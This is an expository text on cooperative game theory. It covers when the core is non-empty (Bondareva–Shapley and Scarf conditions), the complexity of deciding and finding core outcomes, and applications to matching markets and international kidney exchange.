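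Two numbers are commonly used to measure how far such a game is from stability. The cost of stability is the smallest subsidy to the grand coalition that would make the core non-empty, which is 3 here. The least core value is the smallest fee that would have the same effect if each coalition had to pay it to leave. Here it is 2, because (4,14,24) gives each pair 2 less than its worth. *On the Complexity of the Core over Coalition Structures* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2011) shows that deciding whether either number is below a given limit is coNP-complete, as is deciding whether the core is non-empty.

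### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Adding the inequalities for the three pairs works because each player belongs to exactly two pairs. With other coalitions, we may first have to multiply the inequalities by different weights. Let λ_S be the weight of coalition S. The weights are balanced if none is negative and, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. For example, the weights are balanced if each of the three pairs has weight ½.

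Multiplying each inequality x(S) ≥ v(S) by λ_S and adding the results gives x(N) on the left, because each player's payoff appears with a total weight of 1. Any stable vector therefore costs at least the weighted sum of the worths, Σ λ_S v(S). Linear programming duality adds that the best bound of this kind is exact: the largest weighted sum over all balanced weights equals the smallest stable total. It follows that the core is non-empty if and only if

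Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balanced weights.

Bondareva proved this in 1963 and Shapley independently in 1967. A TU game that meets the condition is called balanced.

The weights can be read as a timetable. Each player has one day to spend, and coalition S works for a fraction λ_S of the day and produces that fraction of its worth. In the three-player game, each pair can work for half a day, which produces 4.5 in total. A game is balanced if no timetable produces more than the grand coalition does in a full day. Cohesiveness requires this only for timetables on which every coalition works the whole day.

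We only need to check minimal balanced collections, which are sets of coalitions that have balanced weights but would lose them if we removed any coalition. Three players have six of these: the grand coalition itself, the four ways to split the players into smaller groups, and the three pairs. Four players have 42, five have 1,292 and six have 200,214, so checking them all is practical only for small games.

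### A short proof of emptiness

The linear program has an inequality for almost every one of the 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, but a short list of these inequalities is enough to prove that it has no solution whose total payoff is within the grand coalition's value. This follows from Helly's theorem. If a finite family of more than n convex sets in n-dimensional space has no point in common, then some n + 1 of the sets have no point in common.

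In a TU game, the payoff vectors that a coalition S does not block form a convex set, the half-space x(S) ≥ v(S). The vectors that the grand coalition can achieve form another half-space, x(N) ≤ v(N). If the core is empty, at most n + 1 of these half-spaces are enough to prove it. One of them must be x(N) ≤ v(N), because without it we could satisfy every coalition by giving every player a large enough payoff. The proof therefore needs at most n coalitions, which for 30 players means at most 30 out of more than a billion.

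Greco and colleagues also prove this geometrically. In the three-player game, as the grand coalition's worth rises from 3, the plane of affordable vectors first touches the region that no pair blocks when the worth reaches 4.5. They touch at (1.5,1.5,1.5), where the boundaries of the three pairs' half-spaces meet. In n dimensions, at most n such boundaries are needed to keep the plane from touching the region.

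Given the list, we can compute the worths of the listed coalitions and of N, then solve a linear program with at most n + 1 inequalities. If the program has no solution, the core is empty. Deciding whether the core is non-empty is therefore in coNP for graphs, MC-nets and every other notation from which we can compute worths in polynomial time.

Ieong and Shoham left this question open for MC-nets. They noted that the obvious certificate of non-emptiness, from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, is exponentially long. Scarcello and colleagues settled the question in 2007 by looking for a certificate of emptiness instead. A core vector is not in general a short proof that the core is non-empty, because confirming that no coalition blocks it can be coNP-complete.

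### Hard cases with easy worths

If a game's graph has a negative cut, the coalitions on the two sides of the cut are enough to prove that the core is empty. If the graph has no negative cut, the Shapley value is in the core, as the previous section explained. Deng and Papadimitriou showed that deciding whether the core is non-empty is therefore coNP-complete, and this result carries over to MC-nets.

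Deciding whether the core is empty is easy for some other games. The core of a convex game is never empty. In a weighted voting game whose grand coalition reaches the quota, the core is non-empty exactly when some player has a veto.

Deciding whether the core is empty is still hard for superadditive games. Greco and colleagues prove this with a game built from a logical formula. The game has two players for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", making n players in total. A coalition of s players is worth 2s/n if s is more than n/2. A coalition with exactly one player for each variable is worth 1 + 1/n if the truth values its players represent make the formula true. All other coalitions are worth 0.

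The grand coalition is worth 2, and the coalition of everyone except player i is worth 2 − 2/n, so player i can get at most 2/n in the core. Since this holds for every player and the payoffs add up to 2, each player must get exactly 2/n. Under this equal division, a coalition of half the players gets 1. If its choices make the formula true, it is worth more than 1 and therefore blocks. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

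For the formula "p and q", there are four players, and the only possible core vector gives each of them 0.5. The players for "p true" and "q true" can get 1.25 together, so they block it. To keep the game superadditive in general, the construction uses formulas with one variable that must be true, so that two disjoint coalitions cannot both make the formula true.

### When players may form several coalitions

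So far, we have assumed that the grand coalition must form, even if the players would do better in separate groups. Suppose any two of four players a, b, c and d can win a vote worth 1, and larger coalitions are also worth 1. The grand coalition has only 1 to divide, while ab and cd could earn 2 in total, so the core is empty. If the players may split into ab and cd, each pair can divide its 1 equally. Every possible pair gets exactly its worth and larger groups get more, so no group can gain by leaving.

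Greco and colleagues show that we can treat such cases as ordinary TU games by replacing v(N) with the highest total that any split of the players can produce and leaving the other worths unchanged. A stable split exists exactly when the new game has a non-empty core. In the example, the new v(N) is 2.

Finding the best split can be hard, which raises the complexity of deciding whether a stable split exists. For general games whose worths are easy to compute, this problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given immediate answers to NP questions. For superadditive games, the problem stays coNP-complete because the grand coalition is already a best split. Greco and colleagues credit Elkind and others with showing that allowing splits also makes the problem NP-hard for weighted voting games.

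### Scarf's condition for NTU games

An NTU game has no worths to add up, but balanced collections can still be defined because they depend only on which players belong to which coalitions. In 1967 Scarf used them to give a condition for a non-empty core, which is that the game is balanced. A game is balanced if the grand coalition can secure a payoff vector u for all n players whenever every coalition in some balanced collection can secure for its members the payoffs that u gives them.

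Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core if its feasible sets are closed, comprehensive and bounded above in the sense defined earlier. They do not have to be convex. His proof is based on an algorithm, which the next section describes.

The weights only identify the balanced collections and do not multiply any player's payoffs. The table shows both conditions applied to the three-player game, assuming that players can discard utility in the NTU version.

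| Balanced collection | Weights | TU: the grand coalition must be worth at least | NTU: V(N) must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z alone | 1 each | 0 | (0,0,0) |
| xy, and z alone | 1 each | 3 | (2,1,0) |
| yz, and x alone | 1 each | 3 | (0,2,1) |
| xz, and y alone | 1 each | 3 | (1,0,2) |
| xy, yz and xz | ½ each | 4.5 | (1,1,1) |

The last row of the NTU column follows from the limits on each pair. The pair xz can give x at most 1, xy can give y at most 1, and yz can give z at most 1. The vector (1,1,1) satisfies these limits, and every other vector that satisfies them lies below it.

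V(N) already contains the first four vectors, so Scarf's condition requires only that it also contain (1,1,1). If we add this vector, no pair blocks it, because one member of each pair would still get only 1 by deviating. Its payoffs total only 3, whereas with transfers the grand coalition would need a total of 4.5 for the core to be nonempty.

Scarf's condition holds for many economic models because the grand coalition can mix the plans of smaller ones. One example is an exchange economy in which everyone finds an average of several bundles of goods at least as good as the worst of them. If each coalition in a balanced collection can give its members the payoffs in u, the grand coalition can give each person the weighted average of the bundles they would receive in their own coalitions. The weights of each person's coalitions add up to 1, so this uses exactly the goods that the players own.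 Nobody gets a lower payoff than in u.

The same argument works for public goods that nobody dislikes. In the bus example, riders 1 and 2 can run two buses an hour on line A, and so can riders 1 and 3. Riders 2 and 3 can run six on line B. Each pair can therefore give its members at least 2. Half of each plan adds up to two buses on A and three on B, which cost exactly the riders' $3. The payoffs are (2,5,5), so (2,2,2) is feasible for all three. This is why the core is non-empty in the linear production games that Martínez Mori and Toriello used for their hardness proof.

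### Stable games that are not balanced

Scarf's condition is necessary and sufficient for a nonempty core in TU games, where it is equivalent to the Bondareva–Shapley condition, but it is only sufficient in NTU games. Suppose the grand coalition in the three-player game can reach (2,0,1) instead of (1,1,1). Player x gets 2, the most x can get in any pair, so neither xy nor xz blocks. Player z gets 1, the most z can get in yz, so yz does not block either. The core therefore contains (2,0,1), but the game is not balanced because V(N) still lacks (1,1,1).

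In 1970 Billera generalised Scarf's condition by allowing members of a coalition to have unequal weights. The reason is easiest to see when each feasible set is a half-space. In the earlier game, the pairs' limits are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3 and x₁ + 2x₃ ≤ 3, so players 1 and 3 exchange utility at a different rate from the other pairs. Suppose the grand coalition can divide a total of c in any way.

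A stable vector must reach or exceed each pair's limit. Multiplying the three inequalities by ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓ respectively and adding them gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 4. The vector (1,2,1) sums to 4, so the core is non-empty exactly when c is at least 4. Weights of ½ each would not work, because they would count player 3 more than the other two.

Billera's condition covers more games than Scarf's but is still not necessary in general. In 2004, Predtetchinski and Herings found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Billera gives each coalition one fixed set of weights for its members. Predtetchinski and Herings let these weights vary with the payoff vector, because the rate at which members can trade utility may differ from point to point on a curved or stepped boundary. The core is non-empty exactly when some choice of such weights makes the game balanced in this wider sense. This does not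 give a quick test, because we would still have to find the weights.

### Why short proofs fail in NTU games

In an NTU game, the vectors that a coalition does not block need not form a convex set. In the three-player game, xy does not block a vector if x gets at least 2 or y gets at least 1, and these vectors form an L-shaped region, which is not convex. The vectors that no pair or single player blocks are those at or above one of (1,1,1), (2,0,1), (1,2,0) and (0,1,2).

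This region is not convex. It contains (2,0,1) and (1,2,0) but not their midpoint (1.5,1,0.5), which y and z block because together they can get 2 for y and 1 for z. Helly's theorem therefore does not apply, and a proof that the core is empty may need far more than n coalitions.

For example, suppose that k couples each have €1 to divide, and nobody can get less than €0. A coalition with exactly one member of each couple can secure any payoffs between €0 and €1 for its members, so it blocks a division exactly when each of its members gets less than €1. No other coalition can block. In every division, each couple has at least one member who gets less than €1. A coalition of one such member from each couple blocks the division, so the core is empty.

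A list of coalitions that proves this must contain all 2ᵏ possible coalitions. If one were missing, each of its members could get €0 and each of their partners €1. Every other coalition would then contain someone who already gets €1, so no coalition on the list would block this division. With 15 couples, or 30 players, the list must contain 32,768 coalitions, whereas 30 would be enough in a TU game.

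The argument just given is a short proof of another kind for this game. But other NTU games have no such obvious pattern, and the complexity results below show that short proofs of any kind cannot always exist unless NP equals coNP.

### Σ₂ᴾ and constrained games

The core is non-empty if and only if there is a payoff vector that every coalition fails to block. Σ₂ᴾ ("sigma two P") is the class of problems with this form, where we must decide whether there is an X such that every Y passes a polynomial-time test. Both X and Y must have short descriptions. A familiar example is deciding whether a chess player has a move that works against every possible reply.

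Σ₂ᴾ contains both NP and coNP. If a problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, then unless NP equals coNP, some "yes" answers have no short certificate, and neither do some "no" answers. A program that solves NP problems could test whether one payoff vector is in the core, but a direct search would still have to find the right vector to test.

For TU games with constraints, Greco and colleagues prove that deciding whether the core is non-empty is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The hardness proof uses the same idea as the couples. It starts from the problem of deciding whether we can choose values for some variables so that a formula is true whatever values the other variables take.

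Each variable that we choose has two players, "true" and "false", who must divide 1 between them. A payoff below 1 for the "true" player represents the choice "true". Each of the other variables also has two players, but they get 0. A coalition with one player for every variable can earn something only if the truth values its members represent make the formula false. It can then block a division unless one of its members already gets 1.

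For example, the formula "p or not q", where we choose p, is false only when p is false and q is true, so only the players "p false" and "q true" can block together. If "p false" gets 1, this player cannot gain, so the division is stable. This division corresponds to choosing p to be true, which makes the formula true whatever q is.

For the formula "p and q have the same value", no choice of p works for both values of q, and the core is empty. If the player "p true" gets less than 1, it can block with "q false". Otherwise "p false" gets 0 and can block with "q true".

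The full construction includes one more player, who gets a fixed payoff and cannot block. This player makes the grand coalition worth more than any split, so the result holds even for cohesive games. The constraints, which contain no integer variables, leave testing core membership in coNP but raise deciding whether the core is empty from coNP-complete to Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

To prove that the problem is also in Σ₂ᴾ, Greco and colleagues must show that a non-empty core always contains a vector with a reasonable number of digits. When the constraints have no whole-number variables, the core consists of pieces with flat faces, and the corners of each piece have reasonably few digits. A piece may lack some of its boundary, because blocking requires a strict gain. If all its corners are missing, averaging enough of them gives a point inside the piece that also has reasonably few digits. Whole-number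 variables require extra steps but do not change the result.

The problem falls in the same complexity class under other NTU notations. For example, Scarcello and colleagues prove that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for their NTU version of marginal contribution nets.

### Hedonic games

The core of a hedonic game is nonempty if there is a partition that no coalition blocks. Woeginger proved in 2013 that deciding whether such a partition exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for additive preferences. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (Peters 2015) shows that the problem remains Σ₂ᴾ-complete even if any two players value each other equally and each player cares about only a fixed number of others.

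If every two players value each other equally, some partition is stable against moves by individuals. If a player gains d by moving to another coalition, the other players' total utility also rises by d. A partition with the highest possible total utility is therefore Nash stable. This argument does not extend to groups, because a group that leaves can harm those it leaves behind by more than it gains.

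The existence question can be easy even when the membership test is hard. In the earlier games where players join only groups of friends, testing whether a partition is in the core is coNP-complete, but the core is never empty. We can build a partition in the core by making a largest group of mutual friends into a coalition, setting them aside, and repeating with the remaining players. In any other group of mutual friends, the first member to be set aside was placed while the whole group was still available. That member's coalition is therefore at least as large as the group, so the member has no reason to leave.

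Preferences are dichotomous if each player finds every coalition either acceptable or unacceptable. The ordinary core is again never empty. We can find an outcome in it by repeatedly setting aside a coalition that all its members accept, until no such coalition remains. Only the leftover players could still gain, and no coalition of them is acceptable to all its members. The strong core can be empty, as in the example where x and z both want to live with y. Peters proves that deciding whether the strong core is non-empty is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

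Deciding whether the core is empty is easier in Ballester's notation. It is easy there to test whether a given partition is stable, so a stable partition is a short certificate that the core is nonempty. Ballester proved that the problem is NP-complete.

### Synergy lists

Testing for blocking is also easy with Conitzer and Sandholm's synergy lists. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether the core is non-empty is NP-complete in this notation, for both TU and NTU games. The problem is in NP because a certificate can consist of a split of the players, the payoffs, and the listed vectors that produce them. We then only have to check that no listed coalition blocks.

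Both hardness proofs start from exact cover by 3-sets, again with 3m items. For the TU game, Conitzer and Sandholm make each item a player and add two more players, x and y. Each given 3-set is worth 3. Three other coalitions are worth 6m: all the items with x, all the items with y, and x with y.

These last three coalitions form a larger version of the three-player game, in which the items act as one player. Each player belongs to two of the coalitions, so the payoffs in a stable vector must total at least 9m. The grand coalition can reach 9m only by putting x and y together and earning 3m from the items, which requires an exact cover.

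With six items and the groups abc, cde and def, v(N) is 12 + 6 = 18, exactly enough for the core to be nonempty. The core contains the vector that gives 1 to each item and 6 each to x and y. If aef replaces def, the items contribute only 3, so v(N) is 15 and the core is empty.

The NTU proof adds four players, w, x, y and z, to the items. Each group can give 2 to each of its items, and w, x, y and z can get 3 each by working together. Player w can also work with any single item, which gives 1 to the item and 4 to w. Players x, y and z can also form pairs with the payoffs from the original three-player game, and these pairs are their only way to work together if w works with an item.

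If an exact cover exists, every item can get 2 and the four extra players can get 3 each, and no coalition blocks. If no exact cover exists, some item gets nothing unless it works with w. Player w would gain by joining that item, so w must work with an item in any stable outcome. This leaves x, y and z without w, and whichever pair of them forms, another pair blocks it.

In both proofs, the difficulty lies in finding out what the grand coalition can do. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the problem becomes easy once this information is given. In a TU game, we need only v(N), and can then solve a linear program with one inequality for each listed coalition and one for the grand coalition's total. In an NTU game, we need a list of all the vectors in V(N), which we can test one at a time.

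Supplying v(N) adds one number to the description, but a list of V(N) can be exponentially long, as it is for separate copies of the three-player game. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the input, including this list.

### When only the grand coalition can make transfers

Conitzer and Sandholm call a game hybrid if only some coalitions can transfer utility. If only the grand coalition can, the problem remains NP-complete even when we know v(N). The grand coalition can divide v(N) in infinitely many ways, so we cannot test each one. A linear program does not work either, because the vectors that a smaller coalition does not block still form an L-shaped set.

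The proof uses vertex cover, an NP-complete problem. Given a graph and a number k, the problem is to decide whether some k nodes include at least one end of every edge. For a graph with m nodes, the players are the nodes and three extra players, x, y and z. The two ends of an edge can get 1 each by leaving together. Any two of x, y and z can also leave together, with either one getting 3m and the other 2m. The grand coalition can divide 6m + k as it likes.

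In a core vector, x, y and z must together get at least 6m. If one of them gets less than 2m, each of the other two must get at least 3m, since a player who got less could block with the first. If each gets at least 2m, they also get at least 6m in total. This leaves at most k for the nodes.

Each edge must have an end that gets at least 1, or its two ends would block. The nodes that get at least 1 therefore cover every edge, and there are at most k of them because the nodes have at most k to divide. Conversely, if k nodes cover every edge, we can give 1 to each of them, 0 to the other nodes and 2m each to x, y and z. No coalition blocks this vector.

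For example, in a graph of four nodes in a row, a–b–c–d, nodes b and c cover all three edges, but no single node does. If k is 2, the grand coalition has 26 to divide. It can give 8 each to x, y and z and 1 each to b and c, so the core is non-empty. If k is 1, the grand coalition has only 25, and the core is empty.

The extra players x, y and z keep the game superadditive. Without them, the grand coalition would earn only k, and separate pairs of nodes might earn more. With them, the grand coalition earns 6m + k, which is more than any split can earn, since x, y and z bring in at most 5m and the nodes at most m.

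If the ends of an edge could make transfers too, they would block whenever their payoffs added up to less than 2. A linear inequality would then replace the condition that at least one end gets 1, and we could solve the problem with a linear program again.

### Worths with and without exact certificates

For TU games, two results on deciding whether the core is non-empty seem to contradict each other. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the problem is NP-complete for games represented as synergy lists, while Scarcello and colleagues place it in coNP for any notation from which we can compute worths in "non-deterministic polynomial time". If both results applied to the same games, NP would equal coNP.

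The phrase refers to the wider class mentioned in the discussion of worth oracles. Greco and colleagues define it as the class in which every true statement of the form "the worth of S is exactly w" has a short certificate. For example, if a coalition's worth is the largest prime factor of some number, a list of the number's prime factors proves the worth, however long it took to find them.

Synergy lists do not belong to this class unless NP equals coNP. In the example with six items and no exact cover, the three large coalitions prove that a stable vector needs a total of 18, and the list of these coalitions is as short as Helly's theorem guarantees. But we lack a short proof that the grand coalition cannot reach 18.

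Greco and colleagues write that worths computable in this sense can encode NP-complete problems, such as scheduling and routing problems. This claim needs qualification, because a short certificate for the exact worth would prove whether or not a coalition can reach a given value. The best schedule or route, like the best split, usually has no such certificate.

In the 2011 journal version of their paper on the core, kernel and bargaining set, Greco and colleagues report that general worths computable in polynomial time are no harder to deal with than graphs or MC-nets. They find that complexity increases slightly, and only for the core, when the worths encode NP-hard optimisation problems.

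To see why the increase is small, consider the case where each worth is the value of the best solution to such a problem and solutions are easy to check. If we could get immediate answers to NP questions, we could find v(N) by repeatedly asking whether the grand coalition can reach a given value, halving the range each time. For whole-number worths up to a billion, this takes about 30 questions. We could then ask whether there are at most n coalitions, with solutions proving what they can earn, whose demands cannot all be met by dividing v(N). By Helly's theorem, which applies even when worths are hard to compute, the core is empty exactly when the answer is yes. The problem is therefore in Δ₂ᴾ, which is contained in Σ₂ᴾ.

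## Finding a core outcome

We may know that a game has a core vector without knowing how to find one. In the public goods games where nobody dislikes any good, the core is never empty, so deciding whether it is empty requires no computation. But the proof does not show which plans are stable, and finding a stable plan can be much harder, especially if players cannot make transfers.

### Adding coalitions when a proposal fails

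In a TU game, the core vectors are the solutions of a system of linear inequalities, one for each coalition. We can start with a few of these inequalities and add others only when a proposal violates them. This requires a procedure that checks whether a proposal is in the core and, if not, finds a blocking coalition.

We can try this on the earlier game, in which ab is worth 20, ac 30, bc 40 and all three players together 45. At first we require only that the payoffs add up to 45 and that nobody gets less than 0. We start with (45,0,0), which b and c block because they get nothing and could get 40 together, so we add b + c ≥ 40. Next we try (5,40,0), which gives a and c only 5 in total, so we add a + c ≥ 30. Then we try (0,15,30), which gives a and b only 15 in total, so we add a + b ≥ 20. The only solution left is (5,15,25), which is in the core.

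If we choose proposals poorly, we may have to go through exponentially many coalitions. The ellipsoid method avoids this by always proposing the centre of an ellipsoid that contains all the core vectors, if there are any. When a coalition blocks the centre, its inequality rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. After polynomially many steps, the method has either found a core vector or shown that none exists. Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Matching Games* that if we can test core membership in polynomial time for a class of TU games, we can therefore also find core vectors in polynomial time. For graph games without negative weights, for example, we can find the blocking coalitions with the minimum-cut test.

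In a convex game, we can find a core outcome without a search. We line up the players in any order and pay each one the value they add to the players before them. In the patent example, the order a, b, c gives payoffs of 0, 4 and 6, which no coalition blocks.

The problem is also manageable when there are only a few types of player. *Hard and Easy k-Typed Compact Coalitional Games* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues) defines two players as having the same type if replacing one with the other never changes a coalition's worth. With three types of ten players each, there are 1,330 kinds of coalition, because only the number of members of each type matters. We can also give equal payoffs to players of the same type, since averaging their payoffs in a core vector gives another core vector. This leaves a linear program with three unknowns. But we have to know each player's type, and Greco and colleagues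 show that the problem is intractable if we know only that there are few types. Bounded treewidth also helps. Ieong and Shoham can decide whether the core of an MC-net is empty in time that is exponential only in the treewidth of its graph.

### Owen's resource prices

Owen showed that solving one linear program is enough to find a core vector in the TU version of linear production games, where coalitions sell their goods at fixed prices.

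Suppose Ann has 6 kg of flour, Bob has 4 kg of sugar and Carla has 4 kg of flour. A loaf takes 1 kg of flour and sells for €2. A cake takes 1 kg of flour and 1 kg of sugar and sells for €5. Together the three earn the most, €32, by making four cakes and six loaves.

Owen's method prices the resources so that the players' total stock is worth as little as possible, while the ingredients of each good cost at least as much as the good sells for. Here flour costs €2 per kilogram and sugar €3, so the stock is worth 10 × 2 + 4 × 3 = €32, which equals the revenue. The two amounts are always equal, by linear programming duality.

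If we pay the players what their ingredients are worth, Ann gets €12, Bob €12 and Carla €8. No coalition can earn more by leaving, because its products would sell for at most the value of its ingredients, which its members already receive.

The prices are therefore a short proof that the payoffs are stable, but not every core vector has such a proof. If Ann owned all the flour, Owen's method would give her €20 and Bob €12, but the core would also contain €26 for Ann and €6 for Bob, because alone Ann can earn only €20 and Bob nothing. This is why finding a core vector can be easier than testing one. For example, flow games are linear production games, so Owen's method finds core vectors for them quickly, although testing whether an arbitrary vector is in the core is coNP-complete.

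### Scarf's procedure on the three-player game

Without transfers, we cannot use resource prices to divide revenue. But Scarf's proof that balanced NTU games have a non-empty core contains a procedure for finding a core vector. We can apply this procedure to the three-player game if we add (1,1,1) to V(N), which makes the game balanced.

The procedure starts with a table that has one column for each best vector of each coalition other than N.

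| | x | y | z | xy | yz | xz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player x | 0 | 11 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Player y | 11 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Player z | 11 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers below 10 are real payoffs. The others are placeholders for players outside the coalition. They must be higher than any real payoff, and higher in the columns for single players than in the columns for pairs.

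The procedure keeps two lists of three columns each:

- The coalitions on the timetable list can fill every player's day exactly, so they have balanced weights.
- The payoff list gives each player the lowest number in that player's row among the three columns. No column in the whole table may exceed these payoffs in every row.

The procedure stops when both lists contain the same columns. Each coalition on the list can then secure the payoffs for its members. Since these coalitions have balanced weights and the game is balanced, the grand coalition can secure the payoffs too. A smaller coalition could block them only if its column exceeded them in every row, and no column does. If the grand coalition can still make everyone better off, we raise the payoffs until it cannot.

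| Step | Timetable list | Payoff list | Payoffs to x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x, y, z | y, z, yz | 10, 0, 0 |
| yz replaces y on the timetable list | x, yz, z | y, z, yz | 10, 0, 0 |
| xz replaces y on the payoff list | x, yz, z | xz, z, yz | 1, 2, 0 |
| xz replaces z on the timetable list | x, yz, xz | xz, z, yz | 1, 2, 0 |
| xy replaces z on the payoff list | x, yz, xz | xz, xy, yz | 1, 1, 1 |
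| xy replaces x on the timetable list | xy, yz, xz | xz, xy, yz | 1, 1, 1 |

At the start, everyone works alone all day. The column yz is only on the payoff list, so we bring it into the timetable by giving this pair more and more time. This uses up the time that y and z spend alone. To avoid a tie, we make z's day slightly longer, so y's time alone runs out first and y leaves the timetable list.

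Column y must now leave the payoff list too, and only xz can replace it. If x replaced it, the payoffs would be (0,2,0), and x and z could get 1 and 2 as a pair. If xy replaced it, the payoffs would be (2,1,0), and y and z could get 2 and 1 as a pair. With xz, the payoffs are (1,2,0), which no column exceeds in every row. We then bring xz into the timetable and continue in the same way until each pair works for half the day and the payoffs are (1,1,1).

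If we had not added (1,1,1) to V(N), the procedure would have ended with the same payoffs, but the three players could not have secured them.

The procedure always ends. Each intermediate stage has exactly two neighbours, one reached by changing the timetable list and the other by changing the payoff list, while the starting point has only one neighbour. The path therefore cannot branch or return to an earlier stage, and since there are finitely many stages, it must end at a stage other than the starting point.

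But the path can be exponentially long. If the feasible sets have smooth or sloping boundaries, we also have to approximate them with longer and longer lists of vectors. Martínez Mori and Toriello therefore consider Scarf's theorem to be, in practice, only an existence result.

### PPAD

NP-completeness does not describe the difficulty of this problem well, because the answer to whether a balanced game has a core vector is always "yes". In 1994, Papadimitriou defined a more suitable class, PPAD, which stands for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph".

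The standard PPAD problem is called End of the Line. It can be pictured as a network of one-way roads between towns, where each town has at most one road in and at most one road out. There may be exponentially many towns, so instead of a map we have a short program that gives the towns immediately before and after any given town. We start in a town with a road out but none in, and the task is to find another town that has only one road, in or out. One must exist, since the route from our starting town has to end somewhere, but following it could take exponentially many steps.

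PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to End of the Line in polynomial time. One of them is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. This problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD.

*Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues, 2009) proves that finding a core vector of a balanced NTU game is also PPAD-complete. The problem is in PPAD because of Scarf's procedure and a rule by Todd that gives each step a direction. It remains PPAD-complete even if the input lists the coalitions and their best vectors. In this representation, any coalition not on the list can secure only 0 for each member, and V(N) contains exactly the vectors that balancedness requires.

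If the list gave worths instead of vectors, we could solve the problem with a linear program that has one inequality for each listed coalition. The difficulty therefore comes from the lack of transfers, not the number of coalitions. Kintali and colleagues also show that, unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find an approximate solution with allowed error ε in time polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε.

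Finding a core outcome may be even harder in linear production games without transfers. Solutions to problems in PPAD must be quick to check, but testing whether a vector is in the core of these games is coNP-complete.

### One matching market with and without money

A core outcome is much easier to find in some balanced games. Suppose two pianists, Ann and Bob, want to give concerts with two singers, Carla and Dan. The table shows the fees each pair would earn, with the pianist's fee first.

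| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Bob | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |

If partners can pay each other, this is an assignment game. Each pair has a worth, such as 10 for Ann and Carla, and a larger coalition is worth the most it can earn by splitting into pairs. As with synergy lists, we only have to check whether pairs or single players block. The players' payoffs are a, b, c and d. We minimise a + b + c + d subject to a + c ≥ 10, a + d ≥ 8, b + c ≥ 8 and b + d ≥ 2, with no negative payoffs.

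The minimum is 16, which the players can earn if Ann works with Dan and Bob works with Carla. One solution gives Ann and Carla 5 each and Bob and Dan 3 each. To reach it, Dan pays Ann 1 and Bob pays Carla 1.

In every two-sided market of this kind, the minimum equals the value of the best matching, so the core is never empty. Shapley and Shubik also proved that the core consists exactly of the stable allocations, as *General Matching Games* (2025) recounts.

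If partners cannot pay each other, this is a stable marriage problem, and we can solve it by deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Each pianist asks their favourite singer. A singer who gets several offers provisionally keeps the best one and rejects the others. Rejected pianists then ask the next singer on their list. Here both pianists ask Carla, who keeps Ann and rejects Bob. Bob then asks Dan, who accepts. Ann and Carla get 5 each, and Bob and Dan get 1 each.

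The result is always stable. If a pianist prefers another singer, that singer has already rejected the pianist for someone better, and singers only switch to partners they like more. With n players on each side, the procedure ends after at most n² offers.

Transfers change who works with whom in this market. The matching with the highest total is the only stable one when transfers are allowed. Without transfers, Ann and Carla would leave it to work together, because each would get 5 instead of 4.

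### Roommates and larger groups

The core can be empty if any two players may form a pair. For example, it is empty when there are three players, each pair earns 1, and partners can divide the money as they like. Benedek and colleagues describe a simple test that Biró and others found in 2012. The core is non-empty exactly when allowing half-time pairs would not raise the players' total earnings. In the example, three half-time pairs would earn 1.5 in total, whereas the one full-time pair that can form earns 1.

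To find the best half-time arrangement, we make two copies of each player and put them on opposite sides of a two-sided market. Each possible pair becomes two pairs, each worth half as much. We can then compare the best matching in this market with the best one in the original game, and both are easy to compute.

Without money, finding a core outcome for pairs is the stable roommates problem. Our three-player game is an example with an empty core. Irving's algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a stable matching exists and finds one if it does, provided no player is indifferent between two partners. The problem is also tractable with money.

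Larger groups make the problem harder. With money, if each player can have up to three partners, deciding whether the core is empty is coNP-hard in one-sided markets. In two-sided markets, the core is never empty and we can still find a core vector quickly, but testing whether a given vector is in the core is coNP-complete.

Without money, deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete in Ballester's notation. If groups can form part-time, Scarf's result guarantees that a stable arrangement exists. In the three-player game, for example, each pair can form half the time. But Kintali and colleagues prove that finding such an arrangement is PPAD-complete in general.

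### Kidney exchange between countries

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who would donate one but is incompatible with them. Two such patients can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. Several countries have pooled their patients to find more swaps. Each country wants kidneys for its own patients, and a group of countries may leave if its members can all do better by swapping only among themselves.

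Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus (2024), in *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs*, model international kidney exchange as an NTU game in which the players are countries and each country's utility is the number of its patients who get a kidney. They consider only swaps between two patients and count every transplant equally.

If no country has more than two patients, the core is never empty. For example, suppose three countries have one patient each, and any two of the patients could swap. If the countries could pay each other, the core would be empty, as in the roommates example. Without payments, the two patients who swap already have the kidneys they need, so the third country cannot persuade either of the other two to leave.

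When each country has two patients, Csáji and colleagues find a core outcome by looking for rings of countries in which each country can get kidneys for both its patients through swaps with its neighbours. They set aside the countries in each ring, since these have nothing more to gain. When no rings are left, they look for a plan with as many swaps as possible that still includes all the patients from the rings.

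This plan is stable because any remaining objection would have to come from a chain of countries. The countries at its two ends would go from no kidneys to one, and those in between from one to two. Carrying out the chain's swaps would increase the total number of swaps, but the plan already has as many as possible.

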